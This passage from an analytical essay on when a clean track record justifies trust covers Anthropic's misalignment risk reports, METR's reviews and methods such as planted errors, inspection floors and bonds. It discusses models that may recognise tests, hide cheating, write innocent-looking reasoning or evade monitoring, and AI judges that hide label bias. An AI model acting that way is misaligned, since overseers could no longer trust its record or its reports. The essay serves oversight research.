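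- Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about it in writing, much as a person recognises a face. The absence of any written thought about being in a test would then prove little.
- Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught during training. Fewer visible cases could mean that the model cheated less, or that it had learned to be careful about revealing it.
- Auditors had shown that they could find flaws that researchers had deliberately put into models. But those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was poor evidence that the auditors would notice rare or subtle ones.

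Anthropic had also initially told the reviewers that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When they asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A model under such pressure may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent.

METR was less worried because of "experience with previous models" and the very limited capabilities of Opus 4. It cited both when discussing evaluation awareness, and again when judging it unlikely that the model was misaligned in ways that its written reasoning didn't show.

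Relying on experience with previous models means extending trust in them to a new one, much as regulators clear a medical device because it resembles one already on the market. This experience is some evidence about the new model, since a company's successive models share much of their training. But it can't justify a very low risk rating by itself, just as a software firm's good record with earlier products couldn't show that its next one was extremely reliable. Limited capabilities are stronger evidence of low risk for now, because a model that can't carry out a complex plan is unlikely to do so whatever its motives.

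Anthropic kept using the record as its models improved. Its *Risk Report* (2026) of February and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) of April, which covered a model called Claude Mythos Preview, both list "experience with prior models" as evidence. That evidence was incomplete, because one of the four break-ins, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026 but nobody knew about it until August. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's case for that model as it stood on 11 February, so it could not take the break-in into account. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Most organisations search their own history far less thoroughly, but Claude could miss misconduct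 by other Claude models if they share a blind spot.

#### From very low to low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to mid-July, raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the security blog rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report covers different models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic used only internally, so the higher rating doesn't mean that Opus 4 turned out worse than people thought.

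The argument depends most on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or the ability to evade the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Without that ability, a model with bad intentions would probably have been detected, so a record with no signs of bad intentions is good evidence that the model doesn't have them. If the claim is wrong, much of the other evidence also loses its value. Anthropic, like the treasurer's board, can't tell from a clean record how many failures went undetected.

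Anthropic also distinguishes two kinds of undetected severe misalignment. It considers the pervasive kind, which would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, "very unlikely". For the kind that appears only in particular contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. This difference is reasonable because ordinary use gives a pervasive flaw many chances to appear but may never trigger a context-dependent one, just as handling small sums would not expose a treasurer who steals only large ones. Anthropic bases the weaker claim partly on how many things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe. The limitations listed in the report include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

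METR's response to the new rating was less favourable than in 2025. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

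Their agreement is weaker independent confirmation than METR's in 2025. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight, whereas the earlier team asked Anthropic questions and interviewed an employee. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. These limits don't weaken their criticisms in the same way, because a company has little reason to make its own evidence look worse than it is.

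If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, their good behaviour contributes little to keeping it low. It is as if the board felt safe about its treasurer because she didn't know how to send money abroad. That would be a good reason to leave her alone with the accounts this week, but it would no longer hold once she learned. Her earlier years of clean payments would not replace it, since she could not have stolen the money that way even if she had wanted to.

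A rating of this sort therefore needs someone to keep checking what the models can do. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities models need for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had already saturated by August, meaning the models' scores were too high to tell them apart. A developer in that position could lose its main reason for calling the risk low and not find out until later.

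## Ways to detect and limit unwarranted trust

A clean record doesn't show whether people trust it too much, so an organisation has to test how they use it and limit the harm a mistake could cause. People who rely on a good record assume that it is long enough, that the new action resembles the old ones, that the record is complete, and that the actor's reasons for behaving well still hold, and no single measure tests all four assumptions.

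### Swapping the name

In a name-swap test, some reviewers judge a proposal under its author's name while others judge the same text under another name or none. The test measures how much the author's reputation affects the verdict, but not whether the proposal's premises are true. Huber and colleagues found that a Nobel laureate's name cut the rejection rate from 48% to 23%. The treasurer's board could run this test by sending her request to ten outside accountants and telling only five of them about her 1,000 clean payments.

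AI reviewers are easy to test because a model can judge the same text thousands of times without remembering it. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave ten papers to an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, under 40 invented names and four real universities. The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when an author was shown, a drop equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate. In every field, it also gave papers lower quality scores when they carried the name of a less prestigious university.

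Naming the source of an answer can affect how it is rated without affecting decisions about it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that 40 model versions rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt named the model itself, rather than another model, as the author. In a matched test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer regardless of the named author, though the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The board should therefore compare decisions to approve the transfer, not just opinions of the treasurer.

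Asking reviewers whether a name influenced them is a poor substitute for testing whether it did. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) put false labels on pairs of answers and had six older AI models choose the better one. The models tended to prefer answers labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", but rarely mentioned the labels in more than 2% of their explanations.

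Name swaps fail if reviewers work out who the author is. GPT-4o-mini identified who had really written six of the ten papers until Howell and colleagues disguised them further. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), scientists reviewed 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health with and without identifying details. Reviewers still named the applicant or research group in about 21% of the reviews of redacted applications. Redaction roughly halved the gap between White and Black applicants' scores, but only because White applicants scored worse, and the main planned test was not statistically significant.

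Reviewers may also guess what the test is for. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* makes this criticism of a study that assigned typically White or Black names to the applicants on grant applications and found little or no bias.

### Planting errors

A clean record is complete only if somebody would have noticed any failures. An organization can test this third premise by planting errors to estimate $d$, the share of failures that somebody detects. Suppose the board adds 20 false invoices to the pile the second signatory reads, and the signatory catches eight. Then $d$ is about 40%, and the upper bound on the treasurer's failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.75%, even if people report everything they catch.

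Airports test their security officers, or screeners, with software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

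Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. A planted-error score can therefore be a good way to compare reviewers and still overstate what they would catch in reality. One reason is that planted images can look fake. Screeners thought about a third of them looked unrealistic in research by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

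The detection rate for planted images rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, their scores became less useful for distinguishing between them. Each screener had to see 189 images in half a year for a minimally reliable score, up from 93.

Results also depend on how hard the tests are. Fortune (2015) reported that American screeners missed weapons or explosives in 67 of 70 covert trials. The tests themselves may also need checking. *Aviation Security*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that the agency responsible for the screeners found deficiencies in its own covert testing process that year.

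Experts miss planted errors too. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers. More than 400 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found three errors or fewer.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the work of a coding agent that 36 people were supervising. Participants readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

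A good reputation can lower $d$ directly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. The true error rate was 30%, but when the instructions put it at 3%, the model made 7.2 fewer checks per draft. This was a large reduction, since nine checks were enough to catch every planted error.

Planted errors test only how well people catch those kinds of errors. Someone also has to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss, or the board may pay false invoices that it planted.

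### Scoring reliance in both directions

A reviewer could pass every planted-error test by rejecting everything, so a fair score counts both how often reviewers accept wrong work and how often they reject correct work. Like planted errors, this score tests whether the record is complete, but it also shows whether people distrust the actor too much.

Suppose an AI agent produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 are wrong, and two people review them all.

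| | Reviewer who accepts everything | Reviewer who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work accepted | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Right work rejected | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 89.5% |

The reviewer who accepts everything without looking makes more correct decisions than the one who checks, because the agent is usually right. But if accepting wrong work costs 1,000 dollars and rejecting right work costs 20, the first reviewer's mistakes cost 50,000 dollars and the second's cost 11,900. If both kinds of mistake cost 20 dollars, accepting everything is cheaper, at 1,000 dollars against 2,100. Which reviewer is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs, so an organisation should report the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work separately.

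*EverydayBench* (2026) reports both for an AI judge that checks whether sources support an answer. The judge caught 90.7% of 472 planted failures, but also flagged 11.7% of the answers that nobody had altered. If only 1 answer in 100 were faulty, about 93% of its flags would be false alarms, and people might soon learn to ignore them. (Some of the unaltered answers may have had faults of their own.)

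It also matters whether reviewers can work without the actor's help. Satla and Nagaraj gave AI models directions through simple grids. The models reached the goal 78.8% of the time with helpful directions and 3.8% with misleading ones. A test that used only helpful directions would have made their reliance look sensible. In a second experiment, misleading directions lowered success by 13.5 and 18.75 percentage points in two models that could see the whole map and would have done better without directions.

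Confidence is a poor measure of reliance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Someone has to know the right answers to calculate a reliance score. This is easy when the test uses planted invoices, but much harder for the work people most want to delegate, such as research or legal advice that few others could check.

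### Auditing the record

To audit a record, an auditor removes the trials that nobody checked and those unlike the new action, then applies the usual statistics to the rest. This tests the first three premises together. In the earlier example, suppose that only 12 of the 97 payments the board checked were for more than 10,000 dollars, and that all 12 were clean. The 95% upper bound on the treasurer's failure rate is then 22% for large payments, compared with 3% for all the checked payments. The board can then use conservative Bayesian inference to combine the remaining trials with any other beliefs it can justify.

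The audit also has to look for missing results. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a report that calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 900 checks passed and another 100 never ran, such a report would show 100%. In the same project, an audit stopped running and nobody was warned, and several monitors confirmed steps in the backup process but not that a usable backup existed. The project's operator addressed part of the problem by recreating failures to see whether the tests would catch them.

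Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, propose asking how much a piece of evidence adds to prior belief in a claim, and whether it also supports the opposite claim. A treasurer's record of handling small payments honestly is weak evidence by this test, because a treasurer who steals only large sums would have the same record.

An audit can't recover facts that nobody recorded. Auditors can also influence the result if they decide which trials are comparable after seeing the outcomes. The board should therefore write down its criteria first, including how it will treat near misses.

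### A floor under inspection

An organisation that checks less after every clean year may stop noticing failures. A minimum inspection rate prevents this feedback loop because checks never fall below it, however good the record becomes. The continued inspections keep testing the third premise as the record grows, and can also reveal a change in the actor's motives.

Low rates take a long time to detect anything. If the board inspects a random 5% of payments and 2% of payments break the rules, the chance of catching a violation on any one payment is

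$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

The first detection therefore takes 1,000 payments on average. The chance of at least one detection reaches 50% after 693 payments and 95% after about 3,000. These figures assume that inspections recognise every violation. If they recognise only half, the average doubles to 2,000.

By the time the board catches its first violation, the treasurer will have committed 20 violations on average. If the board inspected every payment, it would catch her first violation, after 50 payments on average. Either way, the board makes about 50 inspections before it finds a violation. A higher inspection rate therefore adds few inspections when the treasurer is dishonest, because the board catches her sooner. Most of the extra inspections are of honest treasurers.

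For rare failures, the number of cases inspected can matter more than the percentage inspected. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that Anthropic staff review at most about 0.0001% of its internal AI agents' activity, or roughly 50 transcripts a week. If staff chose those transcripts at random, they would see a problem that affects 2% of transcripts about once a week, but one that affects 1 in 100,000 only about once every 38 years.

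Automated monitors determine which transcripts people see, which helps people find the problems the monitors detect but not the ones they miss. Reviewing a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors did not flag would test the monitors as well as the agents.

A field study by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and colleagues provides some evidence that the inspection rate affects behaviour. It examined call-centre employees who could earn more by reporting donations that nobody had promised. When the employer appeared to catch fewer false claims, some employees made more of them, but many did not. A minimum inspection rate therefore deters some people, though others would stay honest without it.

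Inspectors also need to look for problems they can recognise. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way* simulates random audits of scientists and notes that auditors would struggle to identify false findings, because studies that overturn them often go unpublished. It suggests looking instead for visible mistakes, such as a clinical trial that reports different outcomes from those in its plan. One project found this mismatch in 58 of 67 recent trials in leading journals.

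A minimum inspection rate of 5% gives little protection against a single disastrous act, because at that rate the act has a 95% chance of going uninspected. High-stakes actions, such as a million-dollar transfer, need a separate check.

### Fresh approval after a change

Trust based on a track record assumes that the new action resembles the old ones, so an organisation can make an approval lapse whenever the actor or the task changes in a way that might matter. A board might approve a treasurer for domestic payments up to 10,000 dollars with a second signature. She would then need fresh approval to pay more, pay abroad or sign alone. An AI agent's approval could lapse when, for example, it gets a new model, a new owner or wider access, or when its errors could do more harm.

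Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. They also say that trust in any system requires knowing exactly which version the evidence is about.

A change of surroundings can matter even if the agent stays the same. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that work inside one organisation, agents that share an environment under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. An organisation can control every agent in the first case, but rules that work there may not be enough once its agents deal with other people's agents.

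Frequent approvals can become a formality, as they did for many users of AI coding agents. If small changes don't need approval, an actor can still change a great deal through many of them, like the medical devices that had little in common with their distant predecessors. To prevent this, reviewers can compare each version with the last one that somebody examined fully, rather than with the one just before it. Fresh approval also has to include new evidence, because a board that only looks at the treasurer's clean record again is repeating its original inference.

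### Protecting people who report near misses

Many near misses are known only to the person who made the mistake. If the treasurer expects the board to punish her for mentioning the 40 payments the bank returned, she will probably keep quiet. Protected reporting is meant to raise $r$, the share of detected failures that people report, and so make the record more complete.

The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The system began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the senders' names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally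 waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

People have less reason to stay silent when those who collect reports don't also impose penalties. The treasurer's association could have an outside accountant collect reports from staff and tell the board only what went wrong.

Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. If reports double, there may be twice as many mistakes, or people may have become twice as willing to admit them. If a treasurer reports mistakes and a predecessor reported none, a board would be wrong to trust the treasurer less for that reason alone. Protecting people who report their own mistakes also does nothing to make a thief confess, so voluntary reporting is much better at revealing accidents than deliberate wrongdoing.

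### Raising the stakes in small steps

The fourth premise is about motives, which inspecting past work can't establish. One way to test it is to start with small stakes, raise them gradually and stop at the first betrayal. The economist Joel Watson analysed this approach in two papers in 1999. *Screening for Mr. Good Bob* (Kreps, 2018), an exploratory draft, works out how fast the stakes can rise.

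David Kreps considers an opportunist who dislikes cooperating and is waiting for a good moment to betray. In each round, behaving well costs this person an amount equal to the stake. Betrayal gains them $B$ times the stake but ends the relationship. A gain in the next round is worth only $\delta$ times as much to them as the same gain now. If the stake is $s$ now and $s'$ in the next round, waiting one more round is better when

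$$\delta B s' - s > B s \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{s'}{s} > \frac{B+1}{\delta B}$$

With $B = 10$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the opportunist waits only if the next stake is more than 22% larger. If the board starts at 1,000 dollars and raises the stake by 20% a round, the opportunist steals the first 1,000 dollars. An honest treasurer reaches one million dollars after 38 rounds, or a little over three years at one round a month.

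A more patient opportunist can defeat this plan. With $B = 100$ and $\delta = 0.99$, the opportunist gains by waiting whenever the stake rises by more than about 2.02% per round. The board would have to limit increases to 2%, and the stake would take 349 monthly rounds, or 29 years, to reach a million dollars.

Starting small also fails if the last step is large. If the board raises the stake gradually to $10,000 and then jumps to $1 million, even the first opportunist will wait for the jump. They would take the $10,000 only if they valued a gain in the next round at about 1% of the same gain now. The earlier steps therefore provide almost no evidence of how someone will act at the last one.

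In Kreps's model, a person deciding how far to trust someone faces several kinds of opportunist, some more willing to wait than others. The person does best by raising the stakes by large percentages at first and smaller percentages later, because the opportunists who remain are the most willing to wait. Organisations often do the opposite, giving someone many small tasks and then full authority.

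The schedule works only if people keep to it. After a few good rounds the treasurer looks safer, and the board will be tempted to skip ahead. An opportunist who expects this has a reason to wait before cheating. Kreps assumes that the person extending trust can commit to a schedule in advance, and admits that readers may doubt this.

### Bonds and liability

A bond is money that an actor loses by misbehaving. Instead of testing the fourth premise, it gives the actor a new reason to behave well. As before, a self-interested treasurer steals when the sum $S$ exceeds $e \times F$, the chance of exposure times what she would lose. With a bond of size $K$, she steals only when

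$$S > e \times (F + K)$$

If someone could steal a million dollars and her position is worth 100,000 dollars to her, a bond of more than 900,000 dollars makes theft unprofitable if exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is only 50%, the bond has to exceed 1.9 million dollars. Bonds therefore work best alongside inspection, because a higher chance of exposure lowers the amount an honest person has to put up.

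A bond works at any stage, so it can deter a patient opportunist who would pass every small test. It may also expose one early, because someone who plans to steal has a reason to refuse the terms. Kreps discusses a contract under which the betrayer must fully compensate the victim. He points out that an opportunist who gains enough from betrayal might sign it, betray every time and pay the damages. The victim would be no worse off financially, but nobody would call this arrangement trust.

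Few honest treasurers have 900,000 dollars to put up as a bond. An insurer can provide the bond instead. This protects the association, but it weakens the deterrent unless the insurer can recover the money from the treasurer. The insurer, like the association, then has a financial reason to investigate her. The terms also have to protect the treasurer, because a dishonest board could invent a fault to keep her money.

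Liability is similar, but the actor pays after the harm is done. It depends on somebody finding the culprit and on the culprit having enough money. Jia Tan was anonymous and the cloth buyer Thomas Moxon left the country, so the threat of a lawsuit would have done little to deter either of them. An AI agent has no savings to lose, so its operator has to bear the liability. Even then, the operator will ignore any harm beyond what its assets can cover.

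### What the measures cost

The simplest measures are cheap compared with a large loss. At 20 dollars a check, inspecting 5% of payments costs 1,000 dollars for every 1,000 payments. Having an accountant verify the million-dollar transfer once costs the same. Hiding names can be much more expensive because of the staff time involved. Staff needed two to eight hours to redact each grant application and another two to four to check it.

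Delay can also do harm. The AI model that kept checking its teammates in Chen's escape game scored worst, mostly because no one submitted a password in time. An association that requires approval for every new supplier may pay its bills late. It makes more sense to delay irreversible actions and let reversible ones go ahead while random checks continue.

Monitoring can also reduce honest effort. In a 2006 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one participant decided how much to do for another, who could impose a minimum. Most people did less when their partner imposed a minimum than when the partner left them free to choose, and many saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to outweigh the benefit of control.

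In these experiments, one person chose to impose the minimum on another. A rule that applies to every treasurer, whatever her record, may seem less insulting, though the experiments didn't test this. The board could introduce its rules before it appoints anyone, so that no treasurer has reason to take an inspection as an accusation.

Lost goodwill also does more harm when a task relies more on voluntary effort. A treasurer who resents constant checks might stop looking for cheaper suppliers, and the board would struggle to notice. She has much less reason to resent one extra signature on a million-dollar transfer.
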